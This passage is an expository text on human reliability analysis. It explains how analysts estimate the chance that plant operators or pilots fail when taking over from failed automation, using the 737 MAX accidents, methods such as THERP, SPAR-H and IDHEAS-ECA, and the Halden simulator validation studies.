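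Time estimates can also be too short because people are busy with something else. The NRC describes a plant where a fire broke out while the leader of the fire brigade was away for a drug test. He believed that leaving the test would count as failing it, so the brigade worked without a leader for about 30 minutes. For plants that want to run with smaller crews, the NRC asks analysts to include such unrelated tasks, along with the log-keeping and phone calls that an emergency creates.

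### Manual backup for digital protection

The same time test applies when operators serve as the backup for a digital protection system. Such systems usually have several identical channels, so that one can fail without disabling the rest. But a hidden design error in the software could disable all of them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A plant's owner can propose manual action as the defence. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) tells reviewers to accept it if four conditions hold:

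- The owner has shown that operators can perform the action reliably in time.
- The equipment they use is unlikely to fail from the same cause.
- They can reach it, and it will work in the conditions of the accident.
- Its displays and controls are good enough to keep the plant within its limits.

Rancho Seco's manual stations would not have met the second condition because they lost power along with the automatic controls. To avoid this, the NRC suggests connecting manual controls downstream of any equipment that the common failure could affect.

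The reviewers must also consider partial failures. If a digital system starts only some of the emergency cooling but indicates that all of it started, operators may take longer to find and correct the problem than if nothing had started. A time estimate based on an obvious failure would then be too short.

### The response Boeing assumed

Aircraft designers cannot give a pilot half an hour to respond, so they assume that pilots will respond quickly. The 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019 showed that some of these assumptions were weak. A false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could reverse each movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the sensor still showed too steep an angle. To stop it permanently, they had to move two cutout switches.

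According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unintended stabilizer movement, immediately trim away the extra force on the controls, and follow the memorized runaway stabilizer procedure if the movement continued. The assumptions were consistent with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance. On that basis, Boeing classed the failure as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", which determined how strict the system's requirements were.

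The NTSB's report does not give the assumed reaction time in seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had relied on pilots reacting within about four seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

Three crews faced the failure on passenger flights:

| Flight | First automatic movement | What the crew did | Outcome |
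|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the aircraft's previous flight | 10 seconds | Reversed several movements, noticed the pattern and used the cutout switches | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | 10 seconds | Reversed more than 20 movements over about six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed, killing all 189 on board |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | 9 seconds | Partly reversed the first movement, reversed the second and used the cutout switches, but the nose remained out of trim | Crashed, killing all 157 on board |

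On the Ethiopian flight, the captain began to trim about three seconds after the first movement ended, or roughly 12 seconds after it started. Pilots could hold the nose up in the meantime by pulling on the control column, so the delay itself did not cause the loss of control. But he restored only part of the trim, and once the cutout switches were off he could not restore the rest electrically. Electric trim was working again about half a minute before impact, according to the flight recorder. MCAS moved the nose down once more five seconds after the crew's last short input.

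Boeing's simulator tests measured pilots' responses only to the movement of the stabilizer. In flight, pilots also had to deal with a stall warning that shook the control column and with conflicting speed and altitude readings. Boeing had therefore measured the time required for a problem that was much simpler to recognize, and used it for the one pilots faced in flight. Even the crew that landed safely took several stabilizer movements to recognize the pattern.

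The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first two, one for the 737 MAX and one for other airliners, were to make manufacturers consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond immediately. The third was to tell foreign regulators. The next two were for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots and for rules requiring their use. The last two were for displays that show pilots which problem to deal with first. The FAA and industry had already reported in a joint study in 2002 that existing methods of validating such assumptions needed improvement. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report was about the assumptions and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

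Estimates for a pilot who is not at the controls must also include the time needed to return to them and become alert. The resting captain of Air France 447 got back to the cockpit 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft had already stalled. Airlines and manufacturers have proposed flying the cruise with one pilot at the controls while the other rests, which would leave nobody to begin the takeover if the first pilot fell ill. Research published in 2025 by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that such flights could not yet be shown to be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty. One problem it identified was sleep inertia, the grogginess that slows thinking after waking, which means a pilot who has been asleep may reach the controls well before being ready to use them.

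### When the crew moves the deadline

The time model so far leaves out that the crew's actions can lengthen or shorten the time available. The Lion Air 610 crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS until the crew retracted them. The pilots of Air France 447 shortened their time by climbing.

The tank example shows how large the effect can be. Three minutes after the failure, the level has fallen by 7.5% of the range and has 22.5% left to fall. Suppose some crews adjust the valve at this point, before they understand the fault.

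| First move at 3 minutes | Level then falls by | Total time available | Probability of running out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% a minute | 12 minutes | 0.04 |
| Opens the valve somewhat | 1% a minute | 25.5 minutes | 0.0001 |
| Closes the valve further | 5% a minute | 7.5 minutes | 0.29 |

If 60% of crews make no early move, 30% open the valve and 10% close it, the overall probability of failure is about 0.05, close to the static model's 0.04. But the 10% of crews that close the valve account for more than half of the failures. An analyst relying on the static model would focus on speeding up all crews, when a display that makes the direction of the fault clear might be more effective.

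Even this table is too simple, because it assumes that the median time crews need stays at 6 minutes. Closing the valve would probably also make diagnosis harder, and slowing the fall could lead a crew to relax and take longer.

### Simulating the plant and the crew together

Dynamic human reliability analysis deals with this by letting a simulated operator act on a simulated plant. A typical program repeats the same cycle every few seconds of simulated time:

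1. The plant model calculates new levels, pressures and temperatures.
2. The operator model receives whatever alarms and readings a person would see.
3. It continues with its current task, such as a step in a procedure, for a time drawn from a distribution.
4. If it completes an action, the plant model changes accordingly.

The run ends when the plant is stable or damaged. After thousands of runs with different random draws, the share that ends in damage is an estimate of the failure probability. The analyst does not have to specify the time available, because it follows from what the plant and the operator do in each run.

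Programs differ in how they represent operators. ADS-IDAC, from the University of Maryland, connects a physical model of a reactor with a model of how crew members gather information, make decisions and act. It splits a scenario into branches wherever the crew or the equipment could behave in more than one way. Idaho National Laboratory's HUNTER models an operator's work as steps in a procedure and adjusts performance influencing factors, such as stress, as the scenario develops. EMRALD, from the same laboratory, represents equipment and tasks as state diagrams and samples when they change state. Analysts can combine the two, using EMRALD for the equipment and HUNTER for the operator. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance* (2024) is part of this work at Idaho.

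An early study, *A Study on Modeling Nuclear Power Plant Operator's Cognitive Behaviors* (Wu, 1999), tested whether a simulated operator could reproduce the time-reliability curves that analysts otherwise get from people. Wu first recorded how people monitored a simulated plant, which yielded curves for detecting 12 faults and for diagnosing nine of them. Wu then programmed a model with similar short-term memory, knowledge and ways of forming hypotheses, ran it many times on the simulated plant, and found that its curves agreed with those from the experiment.

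This agreement supports using such models where full-scale experiments would be too slow or expensive, as Wu intended. But Wu built the model from the same experiment, so the agreement is weaker evidence of how well the model would predict other people's responses to new faults.

Newer work also models how the environment affects people. In *A Dynamic HRA Framework for Persistently Responding to Environmental Changes*, Li and Kirimoto (2026) simulate a sodium-cooled reactor during 24 hours of volcanic ashfall. Ash clogs the filters of the air-cooling system, and workers have to replace them. Removing an old filter shakes ash into the room, which makes it harder for the workers to see whether the new filter is seated properly.

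At each time step, the model updates the ash in the air and the resulting human error probability. The chance that a worker finishes the repair wrongly during a step of length $\Delta t$ is

$$\left(1 - e^{-\mu\,\Delta t}\right) \times \text{HEP}$$

where $\mu$ is the rate at which workers complete the task. The first factor is the chance of finishing during the step, and the HEP is the chance that the finished work is faulty. Li and Kirimoto take the HEP from the part of IDHEAS-ECA that assumes enough time, because the simulation already tracks time and would otherwise count it twice.

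The environment matters more when a repair has to be repeated. Suppose a worker has a 1% chance of fitting a filter badly in clear air and a 10% chance in thick ash. If ashfall forces four replacements, the chance of at least one bad repair is about 4% if the work is done in clear air and 34% if it is done in thick ash. In the model, a failed repair puts the machine out of use for the rest of the run.

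Dynamic methods need many more assumptions than the static formula. As in model checking, the number of combinations grows quickly, so a branching program has to leave out some scenarios or group them. The analyst must also specify how the operator reacts to each reading, including misleading ones. Li and Kirimoto's test case avoids much of this work by starting when the worker already has a repair plan. Simulating a whole takeover would also require modelling how the worker notices the clogged filter and decides what to do.

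## Estimating the probability of a takeover error

A crew with plenty of time can still miss an alarm, blame the wrong equipment or turn a valve the wrong way. Analysts use human reliability analysis (HRA) to combine the probabilities of such errors and of running out of time into a human error probability (HEP) for the takeover. They can then include the HEP in a risk study alongside the failure probabilities of pumps and valves.

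In the storage tank example, the operators have 12 minutes to restore the level by hand after the automatic control fails. *From Human Error Probabilities to Unsafe Control Actions* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The risk study identifies a critical human action in a predefined scenario, and the human reliability analyst then takes a nominal human error probability for that action and adjusts it for performance influencing factors.

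The methods differ in how finely they divide the task, where their nominal values come from and how they combine the factors. In the worked examples below, the HEPs for the tank range from less than 0.01 to about 0.5.

### THERP: steps and dependence

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) divides a task into small steps. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in a draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* and published the final version in 1983. The handbook's tables give human error probabilities for steps such as responding to an alarm, reading a meter or operating a switch. The data came from nuclear plants, simulators, other industries, military work, laboratory experiments and expert opinion.

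The analyst draws the steps as an event tree, which branches into success and failure at each step, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. The tank takeover might have these four steps, with probabilities chosen for illustration:

| Step | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Respond to the alarm | 0.001 |
| Recognize that the level controller has failed | 0.02 |
| Switch the controller to manual | 0.003 |
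| Set the valve correctly | 0.003 |

If failing any one step defeats the takeover, the probability of success is 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.997 × 0.997 = 0.973, and the HEP is 0.027. Diagnosis accounts for most of this, so a second operator who checks the diagnosis could reduce the HEP considerably. If the second operator also has a 0.02 chance of getting it wrong, and the two judgements are independent, the probability that both are wrong is 0.0004 and the HEP falls to about 0.007.

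But two people who look at the same gauge and talk to each other do not judge independently. THERP allows for this with five levels of dependence. If $k$ is the probability that the second person fails when working independently, the probability that they fail after the first person has failed is

$$P = d + (1-d)\,k$$

where $d$ is the degree of dependence.

| Dependence | $d$ | Colleague misses the wrong diagnosis | HEP for the takeover |
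|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.07 | 0.008 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.16 | 0.010 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.51 | 0.017 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.027 |

At high dependence, the colleague catches only about half of the wrong diagnoses. At complete dependence, the check is worthless.

According to *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026), the three intermediate values of $d$ had no documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate $d$ from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. They used students because professionals rarely made errors on such a simple simulator.

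Yang and Park's estimates for eight example pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate depends on only one or two people who failed both actions. For one pair of adjacent steps, the estimate of 100% came from a single participant out of 16. Because at least one person failed both actions in every pair, the examples cannot show how often dependence is absent. Yang and Park present the analysis as preliminary, and it mainly shows that a simulator can supply the kind of data THERP lacked.

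Swain and Guttmann thought their probabilities were adequate for comparing designs and procedures within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. For the tank, THERP is therefore better suited to deciding whether a second checker is worth having than to predicting how many takeovers will fail.

### HEART and SPAR-H: one task and its multipliers

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s, treats the takeover as one task. The analyst chooses the closest match from a short list of generic tasks, each with a base probability $B$. The analyst then selects the "error-producing conditions" that apply. Each has a maximum multiplier $M_i$, and the analyst judges what proportion $p_i$ of the maximum effect is present:

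$$\text{HEP} = B \prod_i \left[(M_i - 1)\,p_i + 1\right]$$

The base probability is 0.003 for restoring a system to its original state, or shifting it to a new one, by following a procedure. Suppose the operators seldom control the tank by hand and have limited time to correct a mistake:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion | Resulting multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situation | 17 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
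| Shortage of time | 11 | 0.5 | 6 |

The human error probability (HEP) is 0.003 × 7.4 × 6, or about 0.13. The proportions assigned to the two conditions are a matter of judgement and have a large effect on the result. An analyst who judged both conditions to be half as severe would get about 0.04.

HEART is quick to use and shows which condition to work on first, but the analyst has to avoid counting the same problem twice. Since the HEP already includes a time shortage, adding the full probability of running out of time from a separate calculation would overstate the risk.

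SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, assigns a nominal human error probability of 0.01 to diagnosis and 0.001 to action. The analyst rates eight factors, such as stress, training and the quality of procedures, and each rating has a fixed multiplier that is applied to the nominal probability. *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events* (Dawson, 2007) contrasts this with ATHEANA, in which experts directly estimate the probability for each situation.

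For diagnosing the tank's fault, suppose the operators have little training in manual control (a multiplier of 10), the procedure is poor (5) and stress is high (2). Multiplying 0.01 by all three gives exactly 1, which would mean that every crew fails. With larger multipliers the result would exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases where at least three factors make performance worse:

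$$\text{HEP} = \frac{N S}{N(S-1)+1}$$

Here $N$ is the nominal HEP and $S$ is the product of the multipliers. With $N = 0.01$ and $S = 100$, the result is 1/1.99, or 0.50. The analyst would then add a smaller probability for errors in carrying out the action.

Adding high stress appears to make almost no difference, because it triggers the correction. With only the first two factors, the analyst multiplies without correcting and also gets 0.50.

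SPAR-H can also lower the human error probability (HEP). It multiplies the HEP by 0.1 if the crew has extra time and by 0.01 if the time is "expansive". In the tank example, the crew has 12 minutes for a job that typically takes 6, so probably neither multiplier would apply.

Erik Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) bases its estimate on how much control people have over their work. In the basic version, the analyst rates nine conditions, and the combined ratings indicate one of four modes of control. The human error probability (HEP) is between 0.001 and 0.1 for a "tactical" crew, which plans ahead and follows procedures, and between 0.1 and 1 for a "scrambled" crew, which acts almost at random. These ranges are so wide that they are useful mainly for deciding which actions need closer study.

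### IDHEAS-ECA: five ways to fail

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, organizes the estimate around five cognitive functions:

- **Detection** is noticing cues or gathering information.
- **Understanding** is making sense of the situation.
- **Decisionmaking** is choosing or planning a response.
- **Action execution** is carrying the response out.
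- **Interteam coordination** is working with other teams.

The analyst considers only the functions the task requires and assesses each one assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. A decision-making failure therefore means that the operator understood the situation correctly but chose badly.

The base probability for each function comes from three factors: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. If their tabulated probabilities are $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$, then

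$$P_{\text{base}} = 1 - (1-P_1)(1-P_2)(1-P_3)$$

Seventeen other factors, such as procedures, displays and noise, can increase this. Each has a weight $w_i$, which is the error rate with the problem present divided by the rate without it:

$$P_{\text{function}} = \frac{P_{\text{base}}}{R}\left[1 + \sum_i (w_i - 1)\right]$$

The recovery factor $R$ accounts for the chance of catching the error in time, and is 1 unless the analyst can justify a higher value. If none of the three base factors causes difficulty, $P_{\text{base}}$ has its minimum value, which is 0.0001 for detection and execution and 0.001 for the other functions.

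For the tank, suppose the operators have trained for the takeover but rarely perform it, and the display does not clearly show whether the valve is under manual or automatic control.

| Function | Inputs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrequent scenario (0.001), a few competing signals (0.003) | 0.004 |
| Understanding | Infrequent scenario (0.01) | 0.01 |
| Decisionmaking | Infrequent scenario (0.01) | 0.01 |
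| Action execution | Infrequent scenario (0.001), continuous manual control (0.0026), unclear division between operator and automation (weight 9) | 0.032 |

One team can do the whole job, so the analyst leaves out interteam coordination. The probability that at least one function fails is the cognitive part of the HEP:

$$P_c = 1 - (0.996)(0.99)(0.99)(0.968) \approx 0.055$$

The time part, $P_t$, was 0.04 for the fixed 12-minute deadline. Combining the two parts as before gives

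$$\text{HEP} = 1 - (1-0.055)(1-0.04) \approx 0.09$$

The analyst estimates $P_t$ assuming that people work at a normal pace. If hurrying makes them more likely to err, the analyst includes that in $P_c$ as time pressure.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what the result depends on:

| Change | HEP |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| The display shows clearly who controls the valve | 0.07 |
| The level reading is misleading | 0.37 |
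| The scenario is unfamiliar and rarely performed | 0.48 |

The last change brings the result close to the SPAR-H figure. Much of the difference between the methods' results for the tank therefore comes from how the analyst describes the situation. Two analysts who agree on the plant, the crew and the method could still disagree about whether a takeover is "infrequently performed" or "unfamiliar".

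The weights also differ greatly in quality. Where research had shown that a factor harms performance but did not give usable error rates, the NRC assigned a placeholder weight of 1.1 or 1.2. Every staffing problem, even a shortage of key personnel, has a weight of 1.1, so it raises the calculated cognitive part of the HEP by only 10%. An analyst could include the delay caused by a small crew, which Rancho Seco avoided by luck, in $P_t$, but only if they knew to look for it.

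### A nuclear example

*Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application* (Hunter, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to direct cooling of a reactor that has lost its feedwater, the drastic option that the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse held back from using.

They estimated 0.003 for detection, 0.001 for understanding and 0.0001 for execution, which gives a $P_c$ of 0.004. For $P_t$, they assumed that crews have 20 minutes and typically need about 5. $P_t$ depended heavily on how much they assumed the time needed varies between crews. With an error factor of 2, meaning roughly one crew in 20 takes more than twice the typical time, $P_t$ was 0.0005. With an error factor of 3, it was 0.02, which made time the main contributor to the HEP. The NRC did not have extensive timing data to choose between the two error factors.

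Hunter's team left out decisionmaking, reasoning that the procedure specifies what operators should do. They acknowledged that a crew might hesitate while trying to restore feedwater, and estimated that this could raise $P_c$ to 0.02. The IDHEAS-ECA manual gives 0.14 for such conflicts between goals, including cases where operators are reluctant to take the correct option and have a viable alternative. The delay at Davis-Besse suggests that the main estimate should include hesitation.

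### What happened before the alarm

These methods take little account of what the operator was doing before the controller failed. HEART's multiplier for prolonged inactivity or repetitive, undemanding work is 1.1 for the first half-hour and 1.05 for each hour after that, which compounds to about 1.6 over an eight-hour shift. That is small compared with the multiplier of 17 for an unfamiliar situation, and small given how quickly vigilance fades.

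IDHEAS-ECA has a base error probability of 0.001 for detection that needs sustained attention. Its mental fatigue factor covers long working hours, lack of sleep and sustained demanding work. An operator watching a quiet plant may have none of these problems and still be out of the loop.

Most methods also omit the automation's past reliability. Suppose one plant's level controller fails every month and another's has run for ten years without a fault. If the two crews have the same training, displays and procedures, these methods give them the same human error probability (HEP), unless the analyst changes another input to reflect the difference.

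Scenario familiarity can serve as a rough substitute. Suppose an improved controller fails once a year instead of ten times, and takeovers become rare enough to move from "infrequently performed" to "unfamiliar". With the IDHEAS-ECA figures for the tank, the HEP rises from 0.09 to 0.48, so the expected number of failed takeovers falls only from about 0.9 a year to 0.5. The plant gets roughly half the benefit it would expect from a 90% cut in controller failures, because its operators have lost practice. This calculation quantifies Bainbridge's irony, but the size of the effect depends on where the analyst draws the line between the two categories.

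IDHEAS-ECA better covers the equipment that operators take over from the automation. It assigns a weight of 10 for execution when a control system does not reset as intended, as happened with the manual stations at Rancho Seco after their power returned. It assigns a weight of 2 for understanding when the system's failure modes are unclear to the crew.

Shin and Kim think increasing automation is a reason to move from calculating human error probabilities (HEPs) to identifying unsafe commands. A predefined scenario and a nominal HEP suit a task that people perform regularly, but are less suited to supervising automation, because the supervisor's task depends on what the automation has just done.

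### Digital control rooms

In a digital control room, operators work through screens and computerized procedures instead of panels of fixed switches. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026) points out that much of what is known about human reliability in nuclear plants comes from manual work in a control room dedicated to one reactor. Small modular reactors may be far more automated, and little operating experience with them is public.

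Analysts have begun applying existing methods to the new control rooms. *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization* uses IDHEAS-ECA in two case studies of how digital systems change operators' work. New equipment can add actions, alter existing ones or change the conditions in which operators perform them, so a plant cannot reuse its old human error probabilities without reassessing them.

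Others have looked for data in event reports. *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) classifies 59 reported events from Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025. In one event, an operator thought the symbol "O" on a valve display meant closed, when it meant open.

The interface contributed to 22 of the events. Of these, 19 also involved a problem with a procedure or with following it, compared with 27 of the 37 events in which the interface played no part. The odds of a procedural problem were 2.35 times as high when the interface was involved, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The reports also cannot yield a human error probability (HEP), because nobody counted how often operators used the same screens without trouble.

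The team's simulator experiment counted successes as well as errors. Six graduate students with nuclear training checked plant readings on screens that contained deliberate traps, such as nearly identical codes and system names. They made 22 errors in 518 checks, or about 4%. The experiment had no comparison group using clearer screens, so it does not show how many of those errors the traps caused.

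The team's main proposal is to treat a mismatch between screen and procedure as a separate factor. This matters because IDHEAS-ECA adds the effects of its weights, so a display problem with a weight of 5 and a procedure problem with a weight of 2 together multiply the base probability by 6. If each problem made the other worse, the true multiplier might be 10 or more. The NRC acknowledges that adding the effects is not always appropriate and that later versions should model such interactions.

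HEART multiplies instead. For the tank, this gives a combined multiplier of 44.4 and an HEP of 0.13, whereas the IDHEAS-ECA rule would give 12.4 and 0.04.

In *InSight-R*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the reliance on expert judgement. They recorded people working in a simulated digital control room and linked each action to the button or display involved. Their program flags steps for closer analysis when people often make errors on them or take unusually long. It also counts how many items on a screen have confusingly similar names, such as "Main Pump Start" and "Main Pump Shutdown".

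Such measurements could make different analysts' ratings of an interface more consistent. They do not directly provide a probability of error, since operators may be slow on a step because it is confusing or because they are taking proper care.

### When the machine and the person fail together

In a risk model, the HEP is the probability of one branch in a sequence of failures. If the tank's automatic level control has a probability of 0.01 of failing during a year, and the takeover has an HEP of 0.01, multiplying them gives a probability of 0.0001 that both fail that year.

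That is correct only if the HEP applies to every kind of controller failure. Suppose a fifth of the failures come from a bad level sensor, and the operators rely on the same sensor. It misleads them so badly that half of those takeovers fail. The analyst has to treat the two groups separately:

$$0.01 \times \left[(0.2 \times 0.5) + (0.8 \times 0.01)\right] \approx 0.0011$$

The probability of a double failure is about 11 times as high as the simple product, because that product used an HEP that assumed a good sensor, even though the sensor is bad in some controller failures. Multiplying 0.01 by the HEP averaged over all controller failures, 0.108, gives the correct probability of 0.00108.

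The calculation also changes which improvement looks worthwhile. Better training might halve the human error probability when the sensor is good, but would lower the total by only about 4%. A second, independent level gauge could remove most of the 93% of the total that comes from a faulty sensor, provided the operators look at the gauge and believe it.

In the 1975 refinery incident, the 737 MAX accidents and Rancho Seco, one fault affected both the automation and the means of taking over from it. An analyst can find such links without a table of human error probabilities by tracing each cause of automation failure through to what the operator would see and touch.

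Large risk models often omit this detail. According to Hunter's team, the NRC's standard models use a single human error probability (HEP) of 0.02 for the direct cooling action at every pressurized-water reactor, in all accidents that start inside the plant. The team's calculations for particular designs and scenarios gave values well above and below its base case. It is unclear how often these differences would change a regulatory decision.

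### The 0.1 credit for answering an alarm

Process companies often use a simpler approach called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst multiplies how often something goes wrong by the probability that each layer of protection fails. For an operator's response to an alarm, analysts usually use a failure probability of 0.1.

Suppose the tank's level controller fails once in ten years. The alarm and operator fail one time in ten, and an automatic switch that stops the pumps at low level fails one time in 100. The pumps then run dry with a frequency of

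$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ per year}$$

Without the operator, the figure would be 0.001. If the company's limit is 0.0001, it must buy a more reliable switch unless crediting the operator brings the figure within that limit.

The 0.1 is a convention, not an estimate for a particular crew. Analysts are supposed to use it only if the alarm is independent of the failure that started the sequence and the operator knows what to do and has enough time to do it. If the tank's alarm uses the same transmitter as the failed controller, analysts cannot count it as protection against a transmitter fault.

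For the tank, 0.1 is close to the HEART result of 0.13 and the IDHEAS-ECA result of 0.09, but it leaves little margin. With the poor display, which slows crews by 30%, the chance of running out of time is 0.14, which exceeds 0.1 even without counting mistakes by the crew.

A flat value also doesn't vary with plant conditions. On an ordinary day, a failure probability of 0.1 may be too pessimistic for a clear alarm with a simple response. During the alarm flood at the Toledo refinery, a 90% chance of a correct response to the fuel gas drum's high-level alarm would have been hard to justify. An upset that causes an alarm flood weakens every alarm-based layer of protection at the same time, when those layers are needed.

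The same problem arises if an analyst counts two alarms that go to the same operator. If the alarms are treated as independent, the probability of missing both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With THERP's high dependence, an operator who misses the first alarm has a 0.55 chance of missing the second, so the combined probability is 0.055. The second alarm therefore reduces the probability of failure by 45%, not 90%. For this reason, careful LOPA analysts credit one operator with only one response, however many alarms prompt it.

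## How well the estimates match real crews

If a method gives a takeover a human error probability (HEP) of 0.09, about nine in 100 such takeovers should fail. Testing this requires comparing predictions with what crews do, but earlier tests of human reliability analysis (HRA) compared the methods with each other, according to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*. Agreement between methods is weak evidence because some are based on others. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) report in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* that SPAR-H's base probabilities were calibrated against THERP and ASEP, and that ASEP is a shortened version of THERP.

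### The Halden test

In 2006, fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through simulated accidents at Halden. Thirteen teams of analysts, using almost as many methods, predicted how the crews would perform. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) describes the precautions against bias: the crews did not know the scenarios beforehand, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before seeing how the crews had performed.

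In one accident, a tube broke inside a steam generator and reactor coolant leaked into the steam system. The crew had to identify and isolate the damaged generator, then cool the reactor and lower its pressure. In the other, the steam generators lost their feedwater. If the crew could not restore it, they had to start direct cooling, which the supervisor at Davis-Besse had been reluctant to do. Each accident had a standard version and a complicated one, in which some readings were wrong or missing.

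| Task | Crews that failed with good readings | Crews that failed with wrong or missing readings |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Start direct cooling before the steam generators dry out | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Close off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The third task gave crews the same problem as Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse. Every crew shut the valve behind the relief valve when the display showed that the relief valve had not closed, but no crew found the leak in time when the relief valve was leaking and the display showed it closed.

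In the feedwater accident, the procedure told crews to start direct cooling once the level in two steam generators fell below 12%. Two of the three level gauges had stuck above 12%. Three crews still started direct cooling in time, but only one had worked out that the gauges were wrong. The other two had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which met a different condition for starting it.

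The complicated versions had other difficulties besides bad readings. The feedwater crews were one operator short and were busy trying to establish a backup water supply, which the researchers had made impossible. Crews "failed" if they missed a limit that was often stricter than a risk study would use. All seven crews that let the steam generators dry out started direct cooling before the core would have been damaged.

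### How the predictions did

For each task, the analysts gave an HEP, the factors they expected to matter and a description of what the crews would do. The assessors gave more weight to the factors and descriptions than to the probabilities, because there were so few crews. They checked the probabilities in this order:

1. Did the hardest tasks get suitably high HEPs?
2. Did the HEPs put the tasks in the right order of difficulty? The assessors judged difficulty from failures, near misses and the trouble they saw crews having.
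3. Did each HEP fall within the range that was plausible given the number of failures?
4. Were the HEPs for easy and hard tasks far enough apart?

Even with the highest and lowest predictions for each task excluded, the human error probabilities for a single task differed by a factor of up to about 100 in the tube rupture and about 10 in the loss of feedwater. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic. The NRC warned regulators about this because they sometimes assume that a particular method always gives values high enough to be safe.

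As a group, the teams ranked the hardest tube rupture tasks correctly, but many individual teams did not. Some gave very easy and very hard tasks human error probabilities within a factor of ten of each other.

The most serious errors were low HEPs for the hardest tasks. One team using ASEP gave the hidden valve leak an HEP of 0.025. If that were right, and the crews were independent, the chance of all seven crews failing would be less than one in 100 billion. The team had assumed that crews have nothing left to diagnose once they are in the right emergency procedure. In the simulator, the crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition while they followed the steps.

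Some predictions were too pessimistic about recovery. Most teams used THERP's dependence rules, under which a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. But all seven crews that missed the first deadline for direct cooling met the second. In the extra 25 minutes, the level readings became flat lines, which made it easier to see that the gauges had failed. One team had given this second task an HEP of 0.31. At that HEP, all seven crews would succeed about 7% of the time, so the result is evidence against the estimate but doesn't rule it out. It suggests analysts should ask what new information a crew will get after its first mistake.

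At least one team of analysts predicted better after feedback on how crews had performed. Forester, Dang and colleagues, in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, report that the ATHEANA team's probabilities were mostly a poor match for the tube rupture results. The team then adjusted to what it had learned about the Halden crews, and its predictions for the feedwater accident were very close to the results. A plant's analysts could do the same with their own crews, though the adjustment might not carry over to another plant.

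### Several teams using the same method

Almost every team at Halden used a different method, so it was hard to tell whether a bad prediction came from the method or from the people using it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by assigning each of four methods to at least two of its nine teams. The teams also visited the American plant whose crews they were assessing, watched a training session and interviewed instructors, none of which the Halden analysts could do.

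Four crews took part, one of which missed the last task because of a simulator fault:

| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Stop the reactor coolant pumps and start a backup pump after losing cooling and seal water | 4 of 4 |
| Isolate a damaged steam generator within 40 minutes, after a loss of feedwater | 3 of 4 |
| Start direct cooling | 0 of 4 |
| Handle a standard tube rupture | 0 of 3 |

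All nine teams correctly gave the standard tube rupture the lowest human error probability (HEP). Most of their other rankings were also right, but some teams wrongly ranked isolating the steam generator as harder than the pump task. Teams using three of the four methods seemed to underestimate how hard the pump task was.

For most tasks, the highest estimated human error probability (HEP) was 10 to 30 times the lowest, but for the standard tube rupture it was about 1,000 times the lowest. Teams using the same method usually agreed to within about a factor of ten. This agreement was closer than at Halden, but the reason is unclear. The plant visits may have helped, and some of the analysts had taken part in the earlier study and learned from it.

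Analysis teams sometimes reached similar human error probabilities (HEPs) for different reasons. One team's HEP for starting direct cooling came mostly from mistakes in carrying it out, although the difficult part was diagnosis. A plant that relied on this analysis might improve its controls even though its operators needed clearer indications. The teams also differed in how they divided a task into steps, how long they thought it would take, and how much credit they gave crews for catching their own mistakes.

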